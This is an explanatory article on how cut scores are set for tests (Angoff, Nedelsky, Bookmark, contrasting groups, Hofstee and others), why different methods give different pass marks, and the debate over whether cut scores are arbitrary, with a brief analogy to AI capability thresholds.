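# Why different standard-setting methods give different cut scores, and what the disagreement shows

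## Cut scores and the methods used to set them

A cut score is the lowest passing score on a test. Licensing boards use cut scores to decide who may practise law or medicine, and schools use them to decide who graduates. Some tests have several, which sort the scores into bands such as basic, proficient and advanced. Choosing cut scores is called standard setting. An organiser brings together a panel of judges who know both the subject and the people who take the test, and leads them through a fixed procedure that turns their opinions into a score.

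In *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 training module, Gregory Cizek mentions a catalogue of 38 standard-setting methods and estimates that three or four of them account for nearly all use. Two methods applied to the same test will probably give different cut scores. *Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy* (2017) treats this as an established result and cites, among others, a 1989 review by the measurement researcher Richard Jaeger. Specialists disagree about what the result means. The question now matters beyond schools and licensing boards, because AI developers also rely on experts to judge how capable a system must be before action is needed.

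### From a description to a number

Michael Kane, who has written much of the theory in this area, distinguishes two things that people confuse in everyday talk: the performance standard and the passing score (*Practice-Based Standard Setting*, The Bar Examiner, 2002). The performance standard is a description in words of how good is good enough. For example, the national assessment of American schoolchildren describes its proficient level as "solid academic performance". No one could tell from that description how many questions a child must answer correctly. The passing score, or cut score, is the point on the test's score scale that represents the description. Kane compares the two to the sides of a coin, with the words explaining what a pass means and the number putting them into effect.

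George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, also give a more technical version of the distinction, drawn from Kane's earlier work. In this version, the performance standard is a boundary on the scale of true scores, and the cut score is a point on the scale of observed scores. A person's true score is the average they would get over endless retakes of equivalent tests, while their observed score is the one they got on the day. So even with a perfectly placed cut score, people who meet the standard will sometimes fail and people who don't will sometimes pass.

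A description of what people should be able to do doesn't settle the cut score. In Kane's example, everyone can agree that a lifeguard should be able to swim out some distance and come back with an unconscious person, but that leaves open how far, how fast and how heavy the person should be. The purpose of the job rules out unreasonable answers, but somebody still has to choose among the reasonable ones. Most tests start from something much vaguer. A school-leaving mathematics test, for example, has no single job to take its standard from, because a future engineer and a future shop assistant need different amounts of mathematics. Kane thinks this vagueness is the deeper problem, because people can accept some imprecision in the cut score if the standard is clear, but without a clear standard there is nothing for the score to approximate.

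The other difficulty is that competence comes in degrees. Candidates one point above and one point below the line are, for practical purposes, equally competent, so the scale has no natural gap for a panel to locate. According to Cizek, early researchers often thought of standard setting as estimating a right answer that a good enough procedure would approach, but from the late 1970s more and more specialists gave up this idea. Zieky and Perie express the later view in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, where they say that there are no "true" cut scores that perfect judges using a perfect method would find. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* likewise describes standards as set rather than found.

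The choice of cut score can still matter a great deal. In Kane's example, the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25 in June 1998. For someone five foot six, the threshold fell from about 170 pounds to about 155. The change reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight.

The cut score a panel produces is usually only a recommendation. A school board or licensing agency then adopts, changes or rejects it, and may change it for its own reasons, such as wanting to give borderline candidates the benefit of the doubt.

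### Methods in which judges rate the questions

Jaeger divided the methods into two families. In test-centered methods, the judges look at the test questions. In examinee-centered methods, they look at people who have taken the test, or at those people's work.

All but one of the test-centered methods described here depend on an imagined person, the borderline examinee, who only just meets the performance standard. The cut score is meant to be the score this person would typically get. Before rating anything, the judges discuss what this person knows and can do. Zieky and Perie suggest panels of 10 to 15. Organisers then combine the judges' results with a mean, a median, or a mean that leaves out the most extreme judges. Many run two or more rounds, and between rounds they show the judges one another's ratings, the real difficulty of the questions and sometimes the failure rate, which is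 the share of test takers who would score below the proposed cut. In a ten-question example that Cizek reprints, the average cut of thirteen judges rose only from 72.6% to 73.8% between rounds, but the standard deviation of their individual cuts fell from 6.90 to 4.65.

**Nedelsky.** Leo Nedelsky published the oldest of these methods in 1954, and it works only for multiple-choice tests. For each question, the judge crosses out the answers that a borderline examinee would recognise as wrong. Nedelsky assumed that the examinee then guesses at random among the remaining answers, so the expected score on the question is 1 divided by the number remaining. If a question has five answers and the judge crosses out two, the expected score is 1/3, or .33. The judge's cut score is the sum of the expected scores for all the questions. If every question on a 50-question test had an expected score of .33,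 the cut score would be 16.5, which Cizek would round up to 17 because a person with 16 has not reached 16.5.

**Angoff.** William Angoff's 1971 method is the most widely used and most studied of the family. The judge estimates the probability that a borderline examinee would answer each question correctly, treating the question as a whole. Judges who dislike probabilities can picture 100 borderline examinees and say how many would get it right. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate should not normally be lower than the chance of guessing correctly. The sum of the probabilities is the judge's cut score. George and colleagues used a plain version of the method on a 50-question psychiatry paper for medical students. Seven psychiatrists agreed on a definition of the borderline student and then rated every question without discussing the ratings. Their average was 58.17, so the pass mark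 was 58 (evidently per cent, since the paper had only 50 questions).

Angoff put the probability version in a footnote. In his main text, the judge decides whether the borderline examinee would answer each question correctly, scores 1 for yes and 0 for no, and adds up the scores. James Impara and Barbara Plake revived this yes/no form in 1997, partly because judges find it easier. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, give an invented example with six judges and twelve questions. In the final round, the judges say yes 58% of the time, which gives a cut score of about 7 out of 12.

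In **Robert Ebel's method**, each judge sorts the questions into twelve boxes by difficulty (easy, medium, hard) and relevance (essential, important, acceptable, questionable), then estimates what percentage of the questions in each box a borderline examinee would get right. The cut score is the sum, over all the boxes, of this percentage multiplied by the number of questions in the box. In Cizek's example, five judges each sort 100 questions, which makes 500 placements. They put 153 of these in the box for important questions of medium difficulty and expect a borderline examinee to get 70% of the questions there right. The average over all the boxes, weighted by the number of placements, is 75.26%, so a pass requires 76 correct answers.

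**Bookmark.** Daniel Lewis, Howard Mitzel and Donald Green introduced this method in 1996, and American school testing programmes adopted it quickly. Before the panel meets, statisticians use data from real test takers to order the questions from easiest to hardest in a booklet, one to a page. The judge works through the booklet, asking whether a borderline examinee would be likely (usually defined as a chance of at least 67%) to answer each question correctly. The judge places a bookmark at the first question where the answer is no.

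The cut score is not the number of pages before the bookmark. It comes from item response theory, a family of models that place people and questions on one scale of ability and difficulty. In a common version, a person of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−1.7a(θ − b)]),

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers. Setting P to .67 and solving gives θ = b + 0.708/(1.7a). That is the ability the bookmark implies. Statisticians combine these abilities across judges and convert the result into a test score.

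A bookmark can produce a higher cut score than its page number suggests. In an example from Cizek and colleagues, twelve judges set the lowest cut on a 50-point reading test for eleven-year-olds in Great Britain. None placed a bookmark beyond the sixth page, yet the cut was 15.25 points, because a child with a 67% chance of answering an easy question correctly will also earn some points on harder ones. (Cizek and colleagues give the average ability as −1.594, but the twelve values they list average −1.65, so the cut should be slightly lower.) The 67% is a convention, and some researchers prefer 50%, which gives a lower cut from the same bookmark.

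**Jaeger.** In Jaeger's 1982 method, each judge decides for every question whether every examinee ought to be able to answer it correctly. Judges may revise their answers after seeing other judges' views and the likely failure rate. The organiser draws separate panels from each group with a stake in the outcome, finds each panel's median cut score, and recommends the lowest median.

### Methods in which judges classify people

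Judges in the examinee-centered methods have a more familiar task. Teachers and supervisors often decide whether someone is good enough, but they rarely estimate how an imaginary person would do on a test question. The judges need to know the people well, and Zieky and Perie strongly advise withholding the test scores from them until they have finished. A judge who sees the scores may start comparing each person's score with the first few instead of judging the person's skills.

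**Borderline group.** The judges pick out actual test takers whose skills they consider not quite adequate but not really inadequate. The median score of this group is the cut score. The median is better than the mean because someone with an extreme score probably did not belong in the group. The method is easy to explain, but borderline people are scarce, and judges are liable to put people in the group because they don't know them well. If the group's scores spread widely over the scale, something has gone wrong.

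**Contrasting groups.** The judges sort test takers into qualified and unqualified. For each test score, the organiser then calculates the percentage of test takers the judges called qualified. This percentage should rise with the score, but it tends to zigzag when few people have each score, so the organiser smooths it, for example by averaging each percentage with its two neighbours. The organiser usually sets the cut score where the smoothed percentage reaches 50%, because test takers above that point are more likely to be qualified than not.

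The 50% rule assumes that passing an unqualified person is as bad as failing a qualified one. Suppose instead that it is r times as bad, and that a proportion p of the people with a given score are qualified. Passing them all does harm r(1 − p) per person, and failing them all does harm p. The two are equal when p = r/(1 + r). If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad, the cut moves up to the score at which 67% are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, to 75%. If failing a qualified person is worse, the cut moves down. Zieky and Perie think this link to decision theory gives the contrasting groups method the strongest rationale of the methods they describe.

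### Hofstee's compromise

Hofstee's method, from the early 1980s, belongs to neither family. Each judge gives the highest cut score they would accept even if everyone passed, the lowest they would accept even if everyone failed, and the highest and lowest failure rates they would tolerate. The organiser averages each answer over the panel, then draws a straight line from the point that pairs the highest cut with the lowest failure rate to the point that pairs the lowest cut with the highest failure rate. The cut score is where this line crosses a curve showing the failure rate that each possible cut would have produced.

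Suppose a panel would accept cuts between 50 and 70 on a 100-point test, and failure rates between 5% and 25%. The line then runs from a cut of 50 with 25% failing to a cut of 70 with 5% failing. If a cut of 60 would actually fail 15% of the test takers, that point is on the line, so the cut score is 60. Sometimes the line doesn't cross the curve of actual failure rates, and the method produces no cut score.

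### One test, two cut scores

A hypothetical test for trainee pharmacy assistants has five dosage calculations. The performance standard is that a trainee can work out routine doses without supervision.

Three trainers apply Angoff's method. Each estimates the probability that a borderline trainee would answer each question correctly.

| Question | Trainer A | Trainer B | Trainer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
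| 1 | .95 | .90 | .85 | .90 |
| 2 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .80 |
| 3 | .80 | .75 | .70 | .75 |
| 4 | .70 | .60 | .65 | .65 |
| 5 | .60 | .55 | .35 | .50 |
| Sum | 3.90 | 3.60 | 3.30 | 3.60 |

The cut score is 3.6. Nobody can score 3.6, and a trainee with 3 falls short of it, so the pass mark is 4.

Now 200 trainees take the test. Supervisors who have watched them at work but don't know their scores classify each one as qualified or unqualified against the same performance standard.

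| Test score | Trainees | Judged qualified | Percentage qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 3 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 5 | 30 | 27 | 90% |

The percentages rise steadily, so they need no smoothing. They cross 50% halfway between 2 and 3, and the pass mark is 3.

With a pass mark of 4, 120 of the 200 trainees fail. With a pass mark of 3, 60 fail. Neither group made a mistake in its exercise. The trainers can defend 4 as their best estimate of what a barely adequate trainee would score, rounded in the usual way. The supervisors can point out that, by their own classification, a pass mark of 3 misclassifies 56 trainees and a pass mark of 4 misclassifies 68. The trainers might reply that the errors are not equally bad, because 37 unqualified trainees pass with a mark of 3 and only 13 with a mark of 4. If the pharmacy agrees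 that passing an unqualified trainee is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the contrasting-groups cut moves to the point where 67% of trainees are qualified, and that method also gives a pass mark of 4.

### Kane's three kinds of evidence

If there is no true cut score to compare a result with, a panel needs another way to defend its result. Kane proposed three kinds of evidence, and Cizek and colleagues list the checks that fall under each. Procedural evidence concerns how the organisers ran the exercise, including whether they chose and trained the judges sensibly, defined the performance standard, followed the method and kept records. Internal evidence concerns whether the judgments are consistent, for example whether the judges agree with one another, whether their ratings match the questions' actual difficulty, and whether a repeat would give nearly the same cut score. External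 evidence is support from outside the exercise, such as the test takers' grades, their results on similar tests, or a failure rate that people who know them find believable.

Comparing methods is a form of external evidence. For example, a panel that has set a cut score with Angoff's method can commission a contrasting-groups study of the same test and check whether the two cut scores are close.

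### Capability thresholds in AI

Decisions about advanced AI systems can have the same two-step structure. A capability threshold, which corresponds to the performance standard, is a described level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has said that something must be done. It might be the ability to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. The operational cut, which corresponds to the cut score, is the evaluation result that the developer or regulator takes to show that a system has reached the threshold, such as 30 of 50 tasks completed. Someone has to judge that the number should be 30 rather than 20 or 40.

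## What the comparison studies found

### Jaeger's review

Jaeger's 1989 review covered twelve studies, with 32 tests in all, in which researchers had tried more than one method on the same test. For each test, he divided the highest cut score by the lowest, and he did the same with the failure rates those cut scores would have produced. Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*, give the median ratio of the cut scores as about 1.5. On a 100-point test, for example, one method might set the pass mark at 50 and another at 75.

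The failure rates were further apart. Linn (2003) reports in *Performance Standards* that their ratios ranged from 1.00, meaning that the methods failed the same number of people, to 29.75, with a median of 2.74. Jaeger concluded that different methods "generally produce markedly different standards when applied to the same test", using "standards" to mean cut scores. He thought this was true whether the same judges used all the methods or each method had its own panel, drawn at random from the same pool.

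Three years before Jaeger's review, Berk reviewed 22 comparisons and also found that the methods gave different average cut scores, according to *A Study of Judgmental Standard Setting Methods* (Washington, 1992). Speakers at a 1994 national conference on standard setting disagreed about a great deal, but Linn notes that they generally accepted that different procedures were likely to give different cut scores. When Kentucky used three methods to set cut scores for its new school tests in 2000, the results again differed widely.

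Jaeger always divided the higher cut score by the lower, so his ratios show the size of a gap but not which method was stricter. Bontempo and colleagues point out that Angoff's method might give the higher score in one comparison and the lower score in the next, and that different studies compared different pairs of methods. Their own analysis, which kept track of direction, left them doubtful that the methods differ systematically at all. Jaeger's ratios also can't fall below 1. Even two panels using the same method would get a ratio above 1 unless they arrived at exactly the same score, so differences between methods don't necessarily account for all of the excess over 1 in a median ratio of 1.5.

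The panels in these studies were often small. Bontempo and colleagues did their own search for comparison studies and ended up with ten, many of which Jaeger had also used. In those ten, the panels using Angoff's method averaged 14 judges, with a standard deviation of 10. In some studies the same people used every method. Brennan and Lockwood (1980) had five judges apply both Angoff's and Nedelsky's methods to a 126-question test in a health-related subject. Halpin and colleagues had five graduate students, five high school teachers and five university staff each apply three methods to a college English test.

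Other researchers gave each method its own panel. Cross and colleagues (1984) split fifteen judges into three panels of five for each of two teaching examinations, and Smith and Smith (1988) assigned 31 judges at random to Angoff or Nedelsky for a high school reading test. In *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, Livingston and Zieky (1983) combined the two designs, comparing two examinee-centered methods with Nedelsky's at four schools and with Angoff's at four others.

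### Four pass marks for one reading test

Jaeger's sources included a 1981 study by Poggio, Glasnapp and Eros of Kansas's minimum competency tests for schoolchildren. The ten tests comprised one in reading and one in mathematics for each of grades 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. Separate groups of teachers set the cut scores, each using one of four methods: Angoff, Ebel, Nedelsky or contrasting groups. Bontempo and colleagues put the panels for the three test-centered methods at about 25 judges per test, which is large for this kind of research.

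Linn reports that on the 60-question grade 8 reading test, the four methods gave cut scores of 28, 39, 43 and 48. Just over 2% of pupils would have failed with the lowest cut score and about 29% with the highest. The cut scores also varied substantially in the other grades.

On each test, Nedelsky's method gave the lowest cut score, followed by contrasting groups, Angoff and Ebel. Nedelsky's method has also tended to give the lowest cut scores in other research. Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002) caution that these lower scores aren't necessarily less accurate, because the earlier studies had no correct passing score to check them against.

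The highest of the four grade 8 cut scores is 1.7 times the lowest, a little above Jaeger's median, but the gap between any two of the methods is usually smaller. The four cut scores make six pairs, with ratios from 1.10 (for 39 and 43) to 1.71 (for 28 and 48) and a median of 1.31. Jaeger's ratio compares only the highest and lowest results in each study, and some studies compared three or four methods. Linn therefore slightly overstates the effect in saying that using a different method typically changes the failure rate by a factor of almost three.

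A follow-up by the same researchers suggests that the gap between two methods' cut scores varies from test to test, so an organiser probably couldn't convert one into the other by adding a fixed amount. Washington describes how, in 1980 and 1982, they randomly assigned about 100 teachers per grade to Angoff's or Ebel's method. They compared Angoff's cut scores with the average scores of pupils whom teachers had classified as minimally competent, which is close to a comparison with the borderline group method. The difference ranged from −3.6 questions in grade 8 reading to 5.52 in grade 6 reading, so Angoff's cut score was the higher of the two on one of these tests and the lower on the other.

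### From cut scores to failure rates

The Kansas cut scores differ by a factor of 1.7, but the failure rates differ by a factor of about 14.

Suppose that the scores on a 100-point test follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The failure rate for a cut score of c is then

F(c) = Φ((c − 70) / 10),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A cut of 50 is two standard deviations below the average, and 2.3% of the test takers fail. A cut of 60 is one standard deviation below the average, and 15.9% fail. The second cut is only 1.2 times the first, but it fails seven times as many people.

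The same ratio of cut scores has less effect higher up the scale:

| Lower cut | Higher cut | Ratio of cuts | Failure rates | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.3% and 15.9% | 7.0 |
| 60 | 72 | 1.2 | 15.9% and 57.9% | 3.7 |
| 70 | 84 | 1.2 | 50.0% and 91.9% | 1.8 |

The ratio of two cut scores compares their distances from zero, though hardly anybody scores near zero. The ratio of their failure rates depends on how many people score between the cuts compared with how many score below both. When the lower cut is far down the scale, almost nobody scores below it, so a modest number of extra failures multiplies the total. Raising the cut from 50 to 51 increases failures by about a quarter, while raising it from 70 to 71 increases them by only 8%.

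Minimum competency tests are an extreme case, because most people are supposed to pass them. In Kansas, about 2 pupils in 100 scored below 28 and another 27 scored between 28 and 48, while the remaining 71 scored 48 or more. (No bell curve fits these figures well. It would need an average of about 55 and a standard deviation of about 13, which would put more than a third of the pupils above the maximum score of 60. The real scores must have bunched near the top, with a long tail below.)

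Guessing makes the ratio of cut scores look even smaller. If each question on the reading test offered four answers, a pupil who guessed every answer would get about 15 right. The lowest cut score is 13 points above that score and the highest is 33 points above it, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.7.

Ratios of failure rates can mislead in the other direction. The same Kansas figures give pass rates of 98% and 71%, a ratio of only 1.4. Jaeger's largest ratio, 29.75, could come from failure rates of 0.4% and 11.9% or from rates of 3% and 89%, which would be very different problems for a school. To judge how much the choice of method matters, a reader needs the failure rates themselves, or the number of people who pass under one method and fail under the other.

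### When the same judges use every method

In Kansas, the teachers who used Ebel's method might have been more demanding than those who used Nedelsky's. A researcher can rule this out by having the same judges use all the methods, but the judges may then remember their first decisions, which will often pull their later cut scores towards the earlier ones.

Washington asked four instructors who had taught the same introductory statistics course to set cut scores for its three exams. Each instructor used the Nedelsky, Ebel and Angoff methods on every exam. The average cut scores still differed from one method to another. To find out which method was best, Washington also compared the pass and fail decisions with the students' results on a separate test of minimum competence. No method matched those results better than the others. With only four judges and three exams, though, he would have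 had trouble detecting anything but a large difference.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, had six judges use four methods in one day. The exam has 250 questions, a fixed pass mark of 60% and a minimum of 40% in each subject. The judges, professors of radiological technology and national examiners, defined the borderline candidate as someone who had worked for just one day since getting the licence. They spent most of the day on the Angoff and Ebel methods, then 40 minutes on the bookmark method and 30 minutes on the Hofstee method. Park and colleagues applied the results to the candidates who took the exam in December 2016.

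| Method | Cut score out of 100 | Candidates failing | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.27 | 970 | 37.0% |
| Bookmark | 64.49 | 593 | 22.6% |
| Ebel | 62.2 | 532 | 20.3% |
| Hofstee | 62 | 532 | 20.3% |

(Two of these numbers need a note. Park and colleagues also give the bookmark cut as 62.49, but the raw score of 161.23 out of 250 works out at 64.49. And the 532 failures for Hofstee may be a slip, since the correlations they report between the methods' decisions fit a figure of about 518.)

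Three of the four cut scores are within 2.5 points of one another, and almost all the disagreement is between Angoff's method and the other three. The highest cut score is only 1.15 times the lowest, so the disagreement is mild by Jaeger's measure. Yet 438 of the 2,622 candidates would pass with Ebel's cut score and fail with Angoff's.

The judges' answers to Hofstee's questions make the Angoff result odder, because it was higher than the maximum cut score they said they would accept. Asked how high a cut score they would accept even if everybody passed, they answered 70 on average. Earlier the same day, the same six judges had arrived at 71.27 by estimating the borderline candidate's chances of answering each question correctly.

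Park and colleagues suggest that the Angoff result differed from the others because the judges had no data on how hard the questions had been for candidates. They also note that the people who write and select the questions do so with a pass mark of 60 in mind, which would help explain why two of the methods gave cut scores near 62. But the judges were examiners and knew the existing pass mark, so they may have favoured a familiar number when they considered the exam as a whole. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does show that different methods can give different cut scores even when the judges are the same.

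### Studies in which the methods nearly agreed

Some comparisons find little or no difference between methods. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023) report that the literature mostly supports the view that different methods give different pass marks, but they call the evidence on Angoff's method mixed. One study they cite found a significant difference between Angoff's method and both the contrasting groups and borderline group methods, while another found no difference between Angoff and contrasting groups.

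A pilot for the Korean medical licensing exam also produced close results. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, had the same 14 judges use both methods on the 320-question exam of January 2022, which 3,305 candidates had taken. The yes/no Angoff method gave a final cut score of 198, which would have failed 4.9% of candidates. The Hofstee method gave 204, which would have failed 6.7%, or about 60 more people. At the existing pass mark of 192, 3.4% failed. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the two cut scores are less than two percentage points apart, and think a board could use either method on its own.

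However, the cut scores changed somewhat during the process, which the final numbers don't show. The judges went through five rounds of the Angoff method, which took 800 minutes including orientation and discussions. They used Hofstee's method twice, before the first Angoff round and after the second.

| Stage | Yes/no Angoff | Hofstee |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 217 (11.8% fail) | 208 (7.9% fail) |
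| After the second Angoff round | 206 (7.1% fail) | 204 (6.7% fail) |
| After the fifth Angoff round | 198 (4.9% fail) | not repeated |

Angoff's cut score was nine points higher than Hofstee's at the first attempt but six points lower by the end, so which method was stricter depended on when the organisers stopped. In their discussion, Kim and colleagues describe Hofstee's cut score as the lower of the two, which was true at the first two stages but not of the final results. The final comparison is also uneven, because the judges completed five rounds of one method and only two of the other. The cut scores were only two points apart after the second Angoff round, the one point at which the judges had just used both methods.

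The judges' estimates were no longer independent by then, because before each new round they saw the panel's average cut score and the pass rate it implied. Over the five rounds, the standard error of their average fell from 4.45 points to 0.91. They already had this information when they used Hofstee's method for the second time, so their first attempts are better evidence of what each method produces separately. Even in those attempts, the cut scores differ by only nine points out of 320, a ratio of 1.04, but the failure rates differ by a factor of about 1.5.

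Dwyer, Wright and colleagues (2016), in *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, report what looks like agreement for one group of test takers and disagreement for another. They studied a clinical skills exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. At each of six stations, examiners scored the trainee's performance against a checklist and gave it an overall rating. Over 18 months, 21 junior trainees, 18 senior trainees and six fellows (newly graduated surgeons in further training) took the exam.

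Eighteen judges, in three groups of six, used the yes/no form of Angoff's method. They went through the checklists twice, once picturing a borderline senior trainee and once a borderline junior one. Dwyer and colleagues compared the resulting cut scores with those from two examinee-centered methods, both based on the examiners' overall ratings. The first was the borderline group method, using the mean instead of the median. The second, borderline regression, fits a straight line relating checklist scores to overall ratings and sets the cut score where the line reaches the borderline rating. The Angoff method therefore used different judgments from the other two, although some of the Angoff judges had also been examiners.

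For senior trainees, Angoff's method gave a pass mark of 57% of the checklist items, and the other two methods gave 53%. The difference was not statistically significant, and no senior trainee failed under any method. For junior trainees, Angoff's method gave a pass mark of 36%, and the other two gave 53%. One of the 21 juniors failed under Angoff's method, and six failed under the others.

The Angoff judges set separate marks for juniors and seniors and expected less of the juniors, while the examinee-centered methods produced a single mark for everyone. For juniors, both the performance standard and the method differed, so the study can't show how much of the 17-point gap came from each. A fairer test would have compared the Angoff mark with a mark based on what examiners considered borderline for a junior, but Dwyer and colleagues had no such mark.

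The agreement for seniors is also weak evidence. No senior failed, so a range of pass marks would have led to the same decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the Angoff mark ran from 49% to 65%, so the data are compatible with a gap of up to 12 points between it and the other methods' 53%. Dwyer and colleagues were still satisfied with Angoff's method for both groups. They defended the lower mark for juniors partly by arguing that a failure rate of nearly 30% was unacceptable, but they could only have known that rate after seeing who would fail.

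## The view that the disagreement shows cut scores to be arbitrary

Some specialists conclude that cut scores are arbitrary and that people should avoid them where they can. Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, made this case in *Standards and Criteria* (1976), before most of the comparison studies existed. The paper set off a fierce debate when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published it in 1978. States such as Oregon and New Jersey were introducing minimum standards for high school graduation, and Glass thought the movement rested on the unexamined assumption that an expert can look at a test and say which score marks the minimum.

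### Glass's argument

Glass began with the way his colleagues chose cut scores, which he called criterion levels. One always required two-thirds of the answers to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", another required 70% and a third 90%. None of them asked how hard the questions would be. Yet two questions on the same narrow skill can differ greatly in difficulty. One reading test checked whether seven-year-olds could recognise the spelling "ir" by having them pick out a word that the teacher read aloud. In one question, 56% correctly chose "firm" over "form" and "farm", while in another, 88% correctly chose "girl" over "goal" and "grill". A rule such as "8 out of 10 correct" would be harsh for questions like the first and lenient for questions like the second.

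More careful methods take account of difficulty, so Glass examined six kinds of method, looking in each for the step where someone picks a number without a good reason to prefer it to nearby numbers. The step is obvious in some of them. An organiser who starts from 100% and allows for human error has to decide whether to allow 5% or 20%. An organiser who borrows a licensing board's standard still has to explain how the board chose it.

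In the more mathematical methods, the step comes later. With decision theory, for example, somebody still has to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. James Block tried another approach in 1972, teaching matrix algebra to 91 eighth-grade pupils and holding different groups to different levels of mastery to see which level led to the best results afterwards. He concluded that the 95% level was best for learning and the 85% level for attitude to algebra. To get a single cut score from this, someone would have to decide how much attitude matters compared with learning.

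Glass had two objections to the methods that rely on a borderline examinee, including Angoff's, Ebel's and Nedelsky's. The first was that minimal competence doesn't exist as a definite level. Whatever reading score someone names as the minimum a parent needs, some successful parents will score lower. Toxicologists had already given up a similar idea, the "minimal lethal dose", because no dose kills most animals of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none.

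His second objection was that judges who try to specify minimal competence anyway "disagree wildly". Andrew and Hecht had just published a study in which eight judges used both Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods on a 180-question professional certification exam. Ebel's method put the cut score at 69% of the questions and Nedelsky's put it at 46%. Glass had no data on the candidates' scores, so he assumed a bell curve with an average score of 90 and a standard deviation of 22.5. On that assumption, he estimated that 7% of candidates would pass with Ebel's cut score and 63% with Nedelsky's.

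His assumptions are slightly inconsistent. He got the standard deviation by supposing that scores ran from 45, the result of pure guessing, to 180, but a bell curve over that range would have an average of 112.5. With that average, the pass rates would be about 30% and 91%. The 7% figure is therefore unreliable, but the correction slightly widens the gap between the methods.

Glass concluded that educators must either make cut scores less arbitrary or stop looking for them and use test results in safer ways, and he favoured the second. He didn't object to every arbitrary decision ("arbitrariness is no bogeyman"), but he thought arbitrary lines could do serious damage. In 1975, a large Florida school district changed its definition of what it then called mental retardation from an IQ below 75 to a combination of several indicators, each with its own cut-off. Few children fell below all the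 cut-offs, so that September many pupils moved from special classes to ordinary ones, where the teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district restored the old definition.

Glass thought the district should reduce the share of pupils in special classes from about 10% to 7% or 8%, and see how the schools coped before deciding what to do next. He suggested that one way to do this was to lower the IQ cut-off slightly, so even his own remedy could involve a cut score. But he rejected the idea that anyone could work out the right one in advance. He proposed that educators judge test results by whether they go up or down, since people who can't agree on whether a reading score is good can usually agree that a rise is better than a fall. He admitted that somebody must still decide how large a fall calls for action, but he thought the gain in clarity was worth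 it.

### The replies

Cizek describes the debate that followed as short and intense, and says it left the field without an agreed theory. James Popham and Ronald Hambleton replied to Glass in 1978 that "arbitrary" has two meanings. A decision can be arbitrary because it depends on judgment, or because somebody made it on a whim. Cut scores are always arbitrary in the first sense, but a panel that knows the subject and thinks hard about what to require can avoid the second.

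Lorrie Shepard reports in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980) that this became the most widely adopted reply to Glass. Shepard, who was also at the University of Colorado, accepted the distinction but didn't think it refuted him. Even the most careful panel has to draw a sharp line through a continuous range of ability, and she thought better techniques would never remove this difficulty.

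Cizek later made careful procedure part of his definition of standard setting, by analogy with due process in law. In his definition, a panel sets a standard by properly following a rational system of rules that produces a number. This answers the charge that cut scores are set on a whim well, but it doesn't help a board choose between two panels that both followed their rules properly but reached different numbers, like the trainers and supervisors in the pharmacy example.

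Popham, Hambleton and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed cut score can be better than none. If schools or licensing boards are going to pass and fail people anyway, a decent test with a debatable cut score may lead to better decisions than whatever they would use instead. Glass answered that having no cut score may be safer and better than having an arbitrary one.

Shepard thought each side could be right, depending on the use of the test. A flawed cut score is better than none only if the test is valid for the decision, if somebody would make a pass/fail decision even without the test, and if the benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people. A teacher who uses a cut score to decide whether a child is ready for the next topic can tolerate a rough one, because the child's later work will soon reveal a mistake. A licensing board can't correct its mistakes so easily,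 but it still has to decide whether to license each candidate.

Shepard thought people who evaluate a school programme shouldn't use cut scores, since they usually don't need to pass or fail anyone. If 10% of pupils fail reading and 35% fail mathematics, the school may be teaching reading better, or the reading test may have a more lenient cut score. A pass rate also leaves out most of what pupils have learned, since it changes only when a pupil's score crosses the cut score.

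In *Cut scores and democracy*, the historian Sherman Dorn objects to defending cut scores by their consequences. He points out that, by this reasoning, a cut score needs no sound basis if it pushes schools to improve, and experts would then be reforming a public institution by deceiving the public. Dorn was unsure whether he had summarised Scriven and Popham fairly. His objection is strongest where officials present a cut score as a scientific finding, and much weaker where a board openly says it chose the number for its likely effects.

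### Linn's argument that the disagreement is error

When Robert Linn took up the question in 2003, far more depended on the answer. The No Child Left Behind Act required every American state to bring all its pupils to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics by 2014. Each state chose its own test and cut scores, and schools that fell behind schedule faced severe penalties.

Linn started from the widely accepted view that there is no true cut score and no best method. A school board could therefore just as reasonably have used a different method and got a different result. Linn argued that if the board wants "proficient" to mean more than "proficient according to the method we happened to use", it should treat the variation in cut scores between methods as statistical error.

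He estimated the size of this error from Kentucky's exercise in 2000, in which the state tried three methods on 18 tests: the bookmark method, contrasting groups, and a newer method devised by Jaeger and Mills. The table shows the percentage of pupils who would have counted as proficient or better on four of the tests.

| Test | Bookmark | Jaeger–Mills | Contrasting groups | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
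| Elementary reading | 56.5% | 15.3% | 29.4% | 20.9 |
| Middle school reading | 61.0% | 10.5% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Middle school mathematics | 19.8% | 17.7% | 25.9% | 4.3 |
| High school science | 19.0% | 2.6% | 30.9% | 14.2 |

Middle school reading had the largest spread of the 18 tests and middle school mathematics the smallest. (Linn gives the average standard deviation as 10.82 points, but the figures in his own tables average 12.9.)

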